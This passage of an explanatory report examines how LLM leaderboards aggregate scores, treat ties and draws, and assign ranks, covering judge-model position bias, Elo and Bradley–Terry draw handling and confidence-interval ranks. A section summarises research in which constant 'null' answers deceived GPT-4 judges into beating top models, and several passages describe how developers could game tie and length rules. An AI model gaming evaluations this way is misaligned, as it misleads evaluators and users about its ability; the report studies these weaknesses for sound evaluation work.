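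Hugging Face tried cutting the saved outputs at the first line break instead. This made DROP scores agree well with the other tests, but it could not restore decimals that the code had already cut off. Correcting the scores properly would have meant regenerating more than half of the answers, and the full update had already taken eight years of graphics processor time. The faulty rules extended beyond Hugging Face, because the leaderboard ran on a widely used test package from EleutherAI, a research group, that closely followed DROP's official code. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone wrote a new version.

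A similar fault remained in GSM8K, the test of school mathematics. Its code cut off outputs at a colon, which penalized models that explained their work at length. According to Hugging Face, several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 0 on it and later did well on a harder mathematics test. A model that deserved 60 on GSM8K but got 0 would lose ten points from its average across six tests. Hugging Face replaced all the leaderboard's tests in 2024.

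### Missing scores and chosen tests

Comparisons based on published scores have many gaps because developers report different tests, whereas a leaderboard that runs every test itself has few. The simplest way to handle the gaps is to average the available scores, but this rewards developers for leaving out hard tests. Amazon's Nova Pro came last on HELM Long Context with an average of 0.392, but leaving out its scores on the two hardest tests would raise its average to 0.583 and put it second.

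Counting a missing score as 0 removes that incentive but penalizes models that nobody has tested yet. Leaving out every model with a missing score is fairer, though it may leave few to compare. Win rates over shared tests avoid mixing easy and hard tests, but a developer can still skip tests its model would lose.

Developers' own reports are hard to combine because they can use different versions of the same test. Stanford CRFM collected the results that developers had already published before HELM Long Context for the 11 models it covers, and found that they had used several versions of two popular tests. Google had used an internal version that outsiders couldn't run, and Meta hadn't specified which version it used.

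Writer, the company behind Palmyra X5, had published a result on only one long-document test, OpenAI's MRCR, in which a model must find and repeat one of several similar passages. When Stanford CRFM ran all five tests, Palmyra came first only on MRCR, where it scored 0.256 against 0.216 for the next model, and it came fourth overall. A reader who relied on Writer's choice of test would have overestimated the model's general ability with long documents. Writer may have chosen MRCR because it was new and prominent, so this isn't evidence that the company hid worse results.

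Another approach is to estimate how hard each test is. Epoch AI's *capabilities index* fits a capability to each model, and a difficulty and a slope to each test. The predicted score follows an S-shaped curve. It is near the guessing level when the test is much too hard for the model and near the maximum when the test is much too easy. A modest score on a hard test can then indicate more capability than a high score on an easy one, so skipping hard tests no longer raises a model's rank automatically. But because the method gives each model a single capability, the estimate will still be too high if a developer reports only the tests that suit its model unusually well.

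### MTEB and newer ranking methods

MTEB is a benchmark for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare. Its leaderboard has moved in the opposite direction from HELM's. It ranked models by average score when Zhang and Hardt studied it, and now uses the Borda count. The change makes sense because MTEB's tasks use measures as different as accuracy, NDCG@10 and correlation, and a point on one is not equivalent to a point on another.

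The drawback is that a model's rank again depends on which other models are entered. A developer that enters small, base and large versions of an embedding model can raise the largest one's rank without meaning to, because the smaller ones act as near-copies.

Swiss-system aggregation, named after a chess tournament format, compares models in rounds. Each round uses a different test and pairs models with similar records. A strong model then has to keep beating other strong models, so weak entrants affect the top of the ranking less. The result can depend on the order of the tests and on the pairings, so the organizer needs to fix both in advance or average the results of many simulated tournaments.

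A ranking method can be stable and still rank models differently than accuracy does. Hariri and colleagues compared each method's ranking after one attempt per question with its own ranking after 80, using the combined questions from their four mathematics contests. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes the models with low Borda counts, was the most consistent, with a correlation of 0.892. But its one-attempt rankings had a correlation of 0.807 with the ranking by 80-attempt accuracy, compared with 0.865 for the plain average.

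The formula also affects which improvements are worth a developer's effort. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on benchmark data as manipulating an election in which the tests are the voters. It assumes that moving up on one test never lowers a model's overall rank, which is true of all four formulas above. Under an average, a developer gains most from the test where points are easiest to gain, while under the Borda count it gains most from the test where many rivals have nearly the same score.

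In HELM Long Context, an example of the second case, Palmyra scored 0.146 on the summary test, and five models scored between 0.148 and 0.161. If Palmyra had scored 0.162, its average would have risen by only 0.003, but it would have gained five points in the Borda count and moved from fourth place to second.

### One rank or several

The practical case for a single rank is strong. The first Open LLM Leaderboard evaluated more than 7,000 models, and few people could compare that many across six separate columns. An average also evens out some of the luck in each test. When tests largely agree, combining them loses little information. For example, model rankings on HELM Long Context had a correlation of 0.90 with those on HELM's general leaderboard, according to Stanford CRFM.

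The case against a single ranking is strongest when groups of users want different things. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Grok-4 was among the top five overall but came last in a ranking based only on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Five separate rankings could predict more than 96% of the votes to within a chosen margin of error, compared with 21% for the single ranking. Some of that gain is automatic, because five rankings can fit the same votes more closely than one. But grouping votes by language produced much clearer differences between models than grouping them at random, so chance does not explain the whole pattern.

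Test averages can hide similar differences. When the Open LLM Leaderboard relaunched in 2024, Llama-3-70B-Instruct came second overall. Hugging Face reported that it had a rescaled score of 4.92 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while the version without instruction training scored 19.67. Someone choosing a model to answer science questions would have learned more from the GPQA scores than from the overall rank.

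## How judge models handle ties, from 2023

Many tests on the combined leaderboards have a right answer, but open-ended tasks such as writing a travel blog post do not. For these tasks, evaluators often ask a judge model which of two answers is better. The judge may call a tie, or its verdict may change when the answers are shown in the opposite order. Evaluators need a rule for scoring both cases, and that rule can raise a model's score even if the model wins no more often.

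### Asking the judge twice

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) and measured how much the order of the answers affected the judge models of the time. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, so neither answer had a built-in advantage. The two answers were often about equally good, which made the test hard. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the questions, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

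The remedy was to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and to count a win only if the same answer won both times. If the verdicts conflicted, the result was a tie.

Swapping is now the most common remedy for position bias, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026). *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of judge models, reports that developers also use it beyond benchmarks, when a judge produces feedback for training other models. *JudgeLM* (2023), however, called the rule a compromise that doubles the cost without making the judge more reliable. Its alternative was to train a judge on examples in both orders, so that the judge would pay more attention to the content.

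### Half a win, no result or a loss

Suppose a judge compares a model with a fixed baseline on 100 prompts. The model wins 20 of them in both orders, loses 50 in both orders and gets conflicting verdicts on 30. Its score depends on the rule for conflicts. The last column shows what happens if 20 of the losses become conflicts.

| Rule for conflicts | 20 wins, 50 losses, 30 conflicts | 20 wins, 30 losses, 50 conflicts |
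|---|---|---|
| Half a win | 35% | 45% |
| Discarded | 28.6% | 40% |
| Loss | 20% | 20% |

The model still has only 20 wins, but its score rises by 10 points under the first rule and by more than 11 under the second. Some of that increase may be fair, since answers that are harder to tell apart from the baseline's are probably better than answers that clearly lose. But the score would rise just as much if the model learned a confident opening line that swayed the judge only when the judge read that answer first.

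Counting conflicts as losses removes this reward, but it heavily penalizes a model that is as good as the baseline. If every prompt produced a conflict, the model would score 50% under the first rule and 0% under the third. Discarding conflicts would leave it with no score. Discarding can also make a tiny sample look decisive, because two wins, no losses and 98 conflicts give a score of 100%.

Excluding ties also makes the judge model look better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of votes about the opening questions with ties and conflicts included, and on 85% with them excluded. The higher figure covers only 859 of the 1,343 votes, and without ties, two judges choosing at random would agree half the time instead of a third of the time.

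Asking the judge once, with the answers in random order, uses fewer calls. In the example, each conflict then has an even chance of becoming a win, so the expected score is 35%, the same as under the half-win rule. With 100 prompts, chance in the 30 conflicts adds a standard deviation of about 2.7 points to the score, but this effect is much smaller with several thousand prompts.

Some benchmarks average the two verdicts. If the judge can only pick a winner, conflicting verdicts average to half a win, the same as a tie. The average can differ from a tie if the judge also grades the margin. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses five verdicts, worth 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, to compare how well models form hypotheses from incomplete evidence. A strong win in one order and a slight loss in the other average 0.625, where MT-Bench's rule would give a tie.

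Arena-Hard, a test built from difficult user prompts, gives strong verdicts more weight. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), it counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. If the two verdicts count separately, a strong win and a slight loss amount to three wins out of four. The same pair of verdicts can be worth 50%, 62.5% or 75%, depending on how they are counted.

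### Whether a conflict means the answers are equal

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), Usami, Hara and colleagues gave three small open models 60 pairs of answers to compare. The answers in each pair differed in wording but met the same requirements on a checklist, so the ideal verdict was a tie. Each model judged every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same answer won twice | Same position won twice | Tie in one order only | Tie in both orders |
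|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

MT-Bench's rule would turn 58 of Llama's 60 verdicts into ties, as intended. It would leave Qwen2.5-14B with 27 clear winners among pairs that the checklist rated equal. Some of those 27 verdicts may be correct, because the answers could have differed in ways the checklist didn't cover, but a judge picking the same answer in both orders doesn't prove that the answer is better.

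A judge can also call too many ties. Stricter instructions stopped Qwen2.5-32B from preferring either of two equal answers. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the judge picked it only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and called a tie the rest of the time. A judge's willingness to call a tie works like a threshold, which the wording of its instructions can change.

Exact copies were easier to judge as ties. In the paper's main test, two Qwen judges compared 102 answers with identical copies and never picked a winner. Llama-3.1-8B also declared a tie for all 40 ordinary copies in an earlier test, but it picked a winner every time when both answers were blank.

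Yorke found similar effects in a much stronger judge. She had GPT-4.1 compare saved answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini on 500 Arena-Hard prompts. When she ran the same comparison again, the outcome changed on 21% of the prompts, but GPT-4.1 mini's score moved by about a point because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

She also asked for the verdict alone, without reasoning. This version left out several other instructions, including one to check for errors. Ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by 4.1 points. Only 4% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. An evaluation that discarded ties would have kept about 81% of its prompts under the first set of instructions and 57% under the second.

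Small differences between identical runs can change a model's rank. Under Arena-Hard's own scoring, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in three identical runs when compared with the benchmark's published results for 27 other models. Its rank changed because several models were within about two points of one another.

### Constant answers that beat the best models

Swapping the order of the answers guards against a judge that favours one position, but not against an answer that can deceive the judge from either position. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with null submissions, each of which returned the same text to every prompt in a benchmark without addressing any of them. GPT-4 was the judge in all three tests.

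| Test | Constant answer | Best verified model, before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The text led the judge to misidentify which parts of its input were the answers it was supposed to compare. Texts that only claimed to be excellent won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful text was designed to win whether it appeared first or second, so the two verdicts would usually agree and the rule for conflicting verdicts would rarely apply. On MT-Bench, the judge graded each answer separately, so there was no order to swap.

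AlpacaEval adjusts win rates for length to stop models from winning by writing more. Because the constant answer was short, this adjustment raised the answer's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested two defences, and neither was enough. The first was to keep the judge's exact instructions secret and publish only paraphrases. They tuned a constant answer on paraphrased instructions. With a small Llama model judging under the original instructions, that answer still won 92.1% of comparisons. The second defence was a filter for unnatural text. When set loosely enough to pass all of GPT-4's ordinary answers, it also passed a constant answer that won 76.8% of comparisons.

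Arena-Hard has since changed its judge. According to Yorke, the documentation for version 2.0 lists Gemini 2.5 as the official judge, with an adjustment for style, and GPT-4.1 as an alternative. It is unclear whether these newer judges could be misled by a constant answer. Testing them with the old text would not settle the question, because an attacker can adapt the text to a new judge. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the version that worked on GPT-4 won 0.4% of comparisons, but 95.1% after an automated search tuned it to that judge. Usami and colleagues' tests don't settle the question either, because they measure whether a judge states a preference between identical answers, not whether an answer can mislead it.

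### Turning long wins into ties

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses ties to counteract this. The benchmark has 1,024 requests from real users. A judge compares each of a model's answers with those of three baseline models and chooses one of five verdicts, worth 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1. A slight win becomes a tie if the winning answer is more than 500 characters longer than the losing one.

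| Verdict for the longer answer | Up to 500 characters longer | More than 500 characters longer |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.5 | 0 |
| Much better | 1 | 1 |

This creates a new threshold at 500 extra characters. A slight win scores half a point up to that limit and nothing beyond it. Past the limit, persuading the judge that an answer is much better, not just slightly better, adds a full point instead of half a point.

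A developer could also use the rule to raise a weaker model's score by shortening answers that would lose anyway, as long as the cuts didn't turn slight losses into heavy ones. If a model loses slightly and the baseline's answer is more than 500 characters longer, the model gets 0 instead of −0.5. Developers can easily find the lengths to aim for, because the baselines are fixed and the leaderboard lets visitors compare answers side by side.

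Each loss converted to a tie adds about 0.016 points to a model's overall score, which ranges from −100 to 100. Before any adjustment for length, GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 1.1 points. Converting about 68 losses to ties, out of 3,072 comparisons, would close that gap.

Lin and colleagues tried limits of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 characters, and no limit, and chose 500 because it agreed best with human votes in Chatbot Arena. The evidence for that choice is thin. Across 14 models, the 500-character limit raised the correlation with the Arena ratings from 0.973 to 0.976 but lowered the correlation between the two rank orders from 0.978 to 0.974. Visitors to the leaderboard can set their own limit, which suits people who want concise answers, but two visitors may then see the same models in different orders.

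### When a judge uses only 20 scores

A judge that grades answers one at a time can create ties without declaring them, by giving two answers the same grade. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied such ties in best-of-N selection, where a system generates several answers to a prompt and a judge picks the one to use.

One experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models and a reference quality score for each answer. GPT-5 graded each answer separately from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. As a result, 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied, compared with 16% under the reference scores.

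Landesberg measured success by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieved:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

If a judge gives the same score to four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the system breaks the tie at random, the expected quality of the chosen answer is about 0.74 and recovery is 0%. Over the 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 21%. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but much of that came from giving higher scores on prompts that had better answers, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

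Asking the judge to compare answers directly recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 had scored both answers the same, although their reference scores differed. When it compared these answers directly, it almost always picked a winner and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could tell many of them apart even though it had scored them equally.

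The improvement may not carry over to choices among more than two answers. The 7,000 pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, and choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four. In a smaller test with four answers per prompt, Landesberg had judges compare all six possible pairs. Recovery was lower than with separate scores, at 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5, and the comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. But this test had only 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21% in the main study that the two settings are hard to compare.

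Grading each answer five times and averaging the scores also reduced ties. In a pilot with 500 prompts, the share with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the judge picked the best answer only slightly more often (51.4% of the time, up from 48.4%).

Breaking ties by an unrelated feature is less reliable. Landesberg used answer length to adjust the scores of five judges. Average recovery rose by 2.6 points because there were fewer ties, but the judges' agreement with the reference on which of two answers was better fell by 3.7 points.

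Coarse scores do less harm in a ranking of models, because an average over thousands of prompts can separate two models that tie on most of them. Coarse scores can still make models look more alike. Zhong and colleagues also had judges grade answers from 1 to 5, and within each subject the averages of their 15 models differed by less than one point. In direct comparisons, the same models' win rates ranged from 9% to 71%.

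### The same dispute over translation metrics

Machine translation researchers had to decide how to treat ties when they evaluated metrics, the programs that score translations automatically. Each year the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks these metrics by how well they agree with human experts. For each source sentence, it checks whether a metric puts pairs of translations in the same order as the experts do.

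Experts often rate two translations as equal, usually because neither contains an error. They did so for 53% of pairs in the 2022 English–German data. Some metrics almost never produce ties because their scores are long decimals. Others, including GEMBA, which asks a GPT model for a score, produce many ties because they use only a few round numbers.

Daniel Deutsch, George Foster and Markus Freitag of Google examined the consequences in their 2023 paper *Ties Matter*, which is unrelated to the voting paper of the same name. They ranked 18 metrics on the same English–German data using three different statistics.

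| Metric | Pairs the metric ties | Rank, WMT's 2021–22 statistic | Rank, WMT's 2017–20 statistic | Rank, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Same score for everything | 100% | 17 | 18 | 18 |

The statistics differ in how they count ties. Let C be the number of pairs that the metric and the experts put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. M is the number that only the metric ties, H the number that only the experts tie, and B the number that both tie. The statistic used from 2017 to 2020 was

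(C − D − M) / (C + D + M).

Under this formula, a tie by the metric counts as an error if the experts saw a difference and gets no credit if they didn't. Ties could therefore only hurt the scores of GEMBA and MaTESe, and both metrics would have scored much higher by breaking every tie at random.

The 2021–22 statistic was undefined for any sentence whose translations all got the same score from a metric, and WMT left such sentences out of that metric's average. Tying all the translations of a difficult sentence therefore removed it from the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded Metric-X's scores into a few broad groups, its result improved by a large margin. These exclusions also partly explain MaTESe's second place, since its average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X did better, by 0.296 to 0.281.

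They proposed plain accuracy instead, the share of all pairs that the metric gets right, including ties:

(C + B) / (C + D + M + H + B).

On its own this would penalize metrics that almost never tie, so they added a procedure called tie calibration:

1. Calculate the difference between the metric's scores for each pair of translations.
2. Try different values of a threshold ε, and treat any pair whose scores differ by less than ε as tied.
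3. Keep the value of ε that gives the highest accuracy.

Suppose a metric scores three translations 0.91, 0.90 and 0.70, and the experts rate the first two as equal and the third as worse. The metric gets two of the three pairs right. With ε at 0.05, the first two translations tie, and the metric gets all three pairs right.

Deutsch and colleagues choose ε on the same data that they then use to rank the metrics. They defend this as the fairest way to compare metrics with different scales, but the chosen threshold doesn't always work on other data. For one metric, a threshold from the 2021 data worked almost as well on the 2022 data for English–German but not for Chinese–English, probably because the experts' Chinese–English scores tied in 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022.

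Under calibrated accuracy, a useless metric also scores close to a good one. A metric that gave every translation the same score was right for 53.4% of the English–German pairs, while the best metric, Metric-X, was right for 60.5%.

Stefano Perrella and colleagues argued in 2024 that WMT's method still favoured metrics with continuous scores and metrics trained to imitate human ratings. Calibration helps explain the advantage of continuous scores. If a metric produces only multiples of five, raising ε past five turns every pair that is five points apart into a tie at once. If a metric's scores have many decimal places, calibration can add ties a few at a time until accuracy is as high as possible.

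"Sentinel" metrics, which are designed to lack information a real metric would need, test for such problems. One uses only the translation, one only the source text and one only the human reference translation. None can measure whether a translation is faithful to its source, so a sound ranking should place them low.

WMT included the sentinels in its 2024 evaluation. *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024) reports results that apparently use calibrated accuracy for individual translations, the latest WMT rule documented in these sources. On literary texts, the sentinel that saw only the source scored 0.532. It cannot distinguish between translations of the same sentence, so it ties them all. BLEU, a long-established metric that compares a translation's wording with a reference, also scored 0.532, perhaps because it scored highest when calibration turned nearly every pair into a tie. The sentinel that saw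 only the translation scored 0.565, ahead of BLEU and several newer metrics.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposes a statistic based on the correlation between score differences. It treats a tie as a difference of zero, so it needs no threshold. The paper uses the sentinels to compare this statistic with others. The sentinel given only the translation ranked between 6th and 16th, depending on the statistic.

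## How arenas count draws and assign ranks, from 2023

People who compare two answers can't always pick a winner. In the arena that LMSYS opened in 2023, an undecided user could keep chatting or press "tie" or "both are bad". Both of these votes count as draws. The site needs one rule for how to score a draw and another for turning scores into ranks, and either rule can move a model up or down the table.

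### What a draw does to an Elo rating

At launch, LMSYS ranked models by their Elo ratings. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, Elo predicts that A will earn

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

points from a comparison, where a win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. After the vote, A's rating changes by K × (S − E_A). S is the number of points A actually earned, and K sets how far one vote can move a rating. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

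Suppose a strong model rated 1200 meets a weak one rated 1000, and K is 32. The strong model's expected score is 0.76.

| Vote | Strong model's new rating | Weak model's new rating |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model wins | 1207.7 | 992.3 |
| Draw | 1191.7 | 1008.3 |
| Weak model wins | 1175.7 | 1024.3 |

The strong model loses slightly more points from a draw than it would have gained from a win. A draw between two models with equal ratings leaves both ratings unchanged.

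Elo also depends on the order of the votes. If two models start at 1000 and win one vote each, whichever won last finishes about three points ahead. That makes sense in chess, where recent games are better evidence of a player's current strength. As Michigan Engineering (2025) points out, AI models don't change between releases, so it is less obvious how to set K for them. LMSYS at first dealt with the effect of vote order by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and recalculating the ratings each time. The Bradley–Terry method it adopted in December 2023 fits all the votes at once, so their order no longer matters. LMSYS still counted each draw as half a win and half a loss, as Elo does.

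### Half a win helps the weaker model

Suppose a weak model wins 20 of its 100 votes against a strong one and loses 80. If these are the only votes, the fitted gap is 241 points on the Elo scale. If users then ask easier questions, and half of the wins and half of the losses become draws, the weak model has 10 wins, 40 losses and 50 draws. Each draw counts as half a win, so its score is 35 out of 100, and the gap shrinks to 108 Elo points.

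The weak model has gained 133 points on its rival without improving. It still wins only one in five votes that aren't draws, so the gap would remain 241 points if the arena ignored draws.

If every model drew equally often, this would mostly narrow the gaps between scores without changing the order. The order can change when some models draw more often than others. In this example, Aster and Birch each face the same opponent in 100 comparisons.

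| Model | Wins | Draws | Losses | Lead if a draw is half a win | Lead if draws are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 60 | 0 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Birch | 30 | 55 | 15 | 53 | 120 |

Aster ranks first under one rule and Birch under the other. Which rule is fairer depends on why Birch draws so often. The draws should count if Birch's answers are about as good as the opponent's, because they are then evidence that the two models are close. But if Birch's users happened to ask questions that any model could answer, the draws are weak evidence about Birch's quality.

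### Models that predict draws

The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of a win or a loss, but not of a draw. Statisticians extended it to include draws with the Rao–Kupper model in 1967 and the Davidson model in 1970.

Rao–Kupper adds a threshold, η. A user names a winner only if one answer seems better by more than η. For models with strengths a and b,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(η − (a − b)))

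P(draw) = (exp(2η) − 1) × P(A beats B) × P(B beats A).

With η at 0, draws disappear and the formula is Bradley–Terry again.

Davidson instead gives the draw its own term, with a parameter ν that sets how common draws are:

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + ν × exp((a + b)/2))

P(draw) = ν × exp((a + b)/2) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + ν × exp((a + b)/2)).

Both draw models predict the most draws between equally strong AI models. With η at 0.5 and ν at 0.65, they predict the same share of draws for equal opponents but different shares for mismatched ones.

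| Difference in strength | Draws under Rao–Kupper | Draws under Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 1 | 19.5% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 12.1% |

A ranking method that predicts draws separately can still count each one as half a win. When every pair meets equally often, Davidson's model ranks competitors by wins plus half their draws, the same order the arena's simpler method gives.

In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues (2025) tested existing tie models on Chatbot Arena votes and found prediction errors of 10% to 20%. One likely reason is that these models use a single threshold for every pair, although two versions of the same chatbot probably draw more often than two unrelated chatbots of similar strength. The
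paper's new model gives each pair a separate threshold, built from a smaller set of parameters for each chatbot, and it matched the observed wins and draws much better.

The rankings changed less than the predictions did. Across the methods compared, the leading models stayed in similar positions, while lower-ranked models moved more. The correlations between rankings ranged from about 0.96 to 1, and at 0.96 two rankings disagree on only 2% of pairs of models. The methods split into two groups according to whether they also accounted for how models' performances vary together, so that choice seems to have affected the order more than the treatment of draws.

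The code LMArena published for its leaderboards contained the Bradley–Terry model and an extension that adjusts for features such as writing style, but not the Rao–Kupper or Davidson models.

### Draws and easy questions

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a draw shows that two models are equally good. They used 106,000 arena votes on text chatbots, 24,000 on search systems and 30,000 on models that read images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

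The researchers went through the votes in chronological order. Before each vote, they used the current ratings to predict a win, loss or draw, then updated the ratings with the actual result. They ran each of four rating systems twice, once updating the ratings after every vote and once leaving them unchanged after draws. Both times, they included draws when scoring the predictions.

| Rating system | Average relative gain in accuracy from ignoring draws |
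|---|---|
| Elo | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, updated after each vote | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 0.5% |

These gains are small in absolute terms. On the search votes, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. But leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so using less data does not explain the gain. Nor did the gain come from predicting wins better at the expense of draws, because predictions of both could improve together.

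GPT-4.1 then rated 3,000 of the text questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity, which usually have one right answer. Most other ratings made no clear difference, though the most subjective questions had fewer draws.

Draws were about equally common at almost every size of gap between the two models' ratings, and only slightly rarer among the most mismatched tenth of pairs. Rao–Kupper and Davidson both assume that draws become less common as the gap grows, which may partly explain why they fit arena votes badly.

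This is good evidence that a draw is a weak sign of equal ability, but weaker evidence about the published leaderboard, because Tang and colleagues measured predictions, not changes in rank. They also updated their Bradley–Terry ratings after every vote, whereas the arena fits all its votes together. The study puts all draws in one category, so it can't separate draws between two good answers from draws between two bad ones.

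The study also does not show that any developer has gained rank through draws. It makes an accidental gain plausible, since a run of easy questions would move a weak model's score towards its opponents'. A developer would find this hard to arrange, because users write the questions and don't know which models will answer. Training a weak model to give the same safe answer as its rivals might produce more draws, but Tang and colleagues did not test that.

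Ignoring draws would not entirely remove the incentive. A model that turned losses into draws would still raise its share of the remaining votes, as with a judge model's conflicting verdicts.

The way a site collects votes can also change how many draws it gets. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models, and on May 12 it began counting these votes. According to its changelog, it discards a comparison if the user skips the vote, so every vote it keeps has a winner. If the people who skip are mostly those who would have pressed "tie", these votes will show larger gaps between strong and weak models than the older votes. Models added after the change may also have a different mix of votes from those added before it. Arena corrected for two other biases in the new votes, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the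 company whose model wrote the earlier part of the chat, but the changelog gives no estimate of the effect of losing the draws.

### How a model with few votes could share first place

Once it has scores, an arena still has to assign ranks. By March 2024, LMSYS was using the confidence interval around each score for this:

rank of M = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above M's upper end.

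The site labelled the column "Rank (UB)", for upper bound. LLMArena, a Russian arena that adapted the original code, calls one model "statistically better" than another if its entire 95% interval lies above the other's.

The rule matches the published tables. In June 2024, LMSYS gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo joint third place in its first ranking of models that read images. Their intervals were 1165–1181 and 1158–1177, so neither was clearly better. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash shared fifth place, and no model was fourth.

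A model with few votes has a wide interval, so it is hard for any rival to be clearly better. In this example, Cedar is new.

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 1410 | 1406–1414 | 1 |
| Birch | 1401 | 1397–1405 | 2 |
| Cedar | 1394 | 1380–1408 | 1 |

Cedar has the lowest score but shares first place, because the upper end of its interval, 1408, is above Aster's lower end of 1406. Birch scores seven points more than Cedar but ranks below it, because users have voted on Birch often enough to show that it is worse than Aster. If Cedar had about four times as many votes and its score stayed at 1394, its interval would shrink to roughly 1387–1401 and it would drop to joint second.

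A lower-scoring model also outranked a higher-scoring one on the real leaderboard. Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the arena's table from June 25, 2025, lists a MiniMax model in 11th place with a score of 1373 and a DeepSeek model in 13th with 1375. The MiniMax model had 3,895 votes and a confidence interval that reached 1382. The DeepSeek model had 19,430 votes, and its interval reached 1379. Two other models had intervals starting at 1380 and 1381, so they counted as better than the DeepSeek model but not the MiniMax one. An Anthropic model that also scored 1373, with 18,287 votes, tied for 13th.

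Rounding made some ranks in that table impossible to check. A Google model in fourth place had an upper end of 1425, and an OpenAI model in joint third had a lower end of 1425. On these printed figures, neither model is above the other, so the Google model should also have been third. Before rounding, the OpenAI model's lower end must have been slightly higher than the Google model's upper end.

The old rule was designed to avoid giving any model a worse rank than its true one, and LMSYS shows that it will rarely do so if the intervals hold for all the models at once. To guard against ranks that are too good, the rule would instead have to count every rival whose upper end is above M's lower end. "Joint first" therefore meant only that the votes were not enough to rule the model out as the best, which is a much weaker claim than most readers would take from it.

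A change in the statistical method could also improve ranks across the whole table. On July 23, 2025, Arena began giving more weight to comparisons between models that rarely met. This widened the intervals around the scores, and Arena warned in its changelog that more models would tie. If every interval widens while the scores stay the same, a model's rank under the old rule can only stay the same or improve.

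### The raw rank and the rank spread

The arena dropped shared ranks on November 14, 2025, the date of LMArena's post announcing its new method. Each model now has a raw rank, which is its position by score, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. Arena's (2026) help page, updated in March, still describes both columns.

The formulas for the spread are:

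best rank of M = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above M's upper end

worst rank of M = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above M's lower end.

The best rank is the old rank, renamed. This report adds the word "other" to the second formula to correct an error. Arena's published version counts every model whose upper end is above M's lower end, which always includes M itself, so a model alone on a leaderboard would have a worst rank of second.

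The post also states that "two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap". This is wrong if a tie means that the votes can't separate two models, as an example with three models can show.

| Model | Interval | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1400–1410 | 1 | 2 |
| N | 1395–1399 | 2 | 3 |
| P | 1390–1412 | 1 | 3 |

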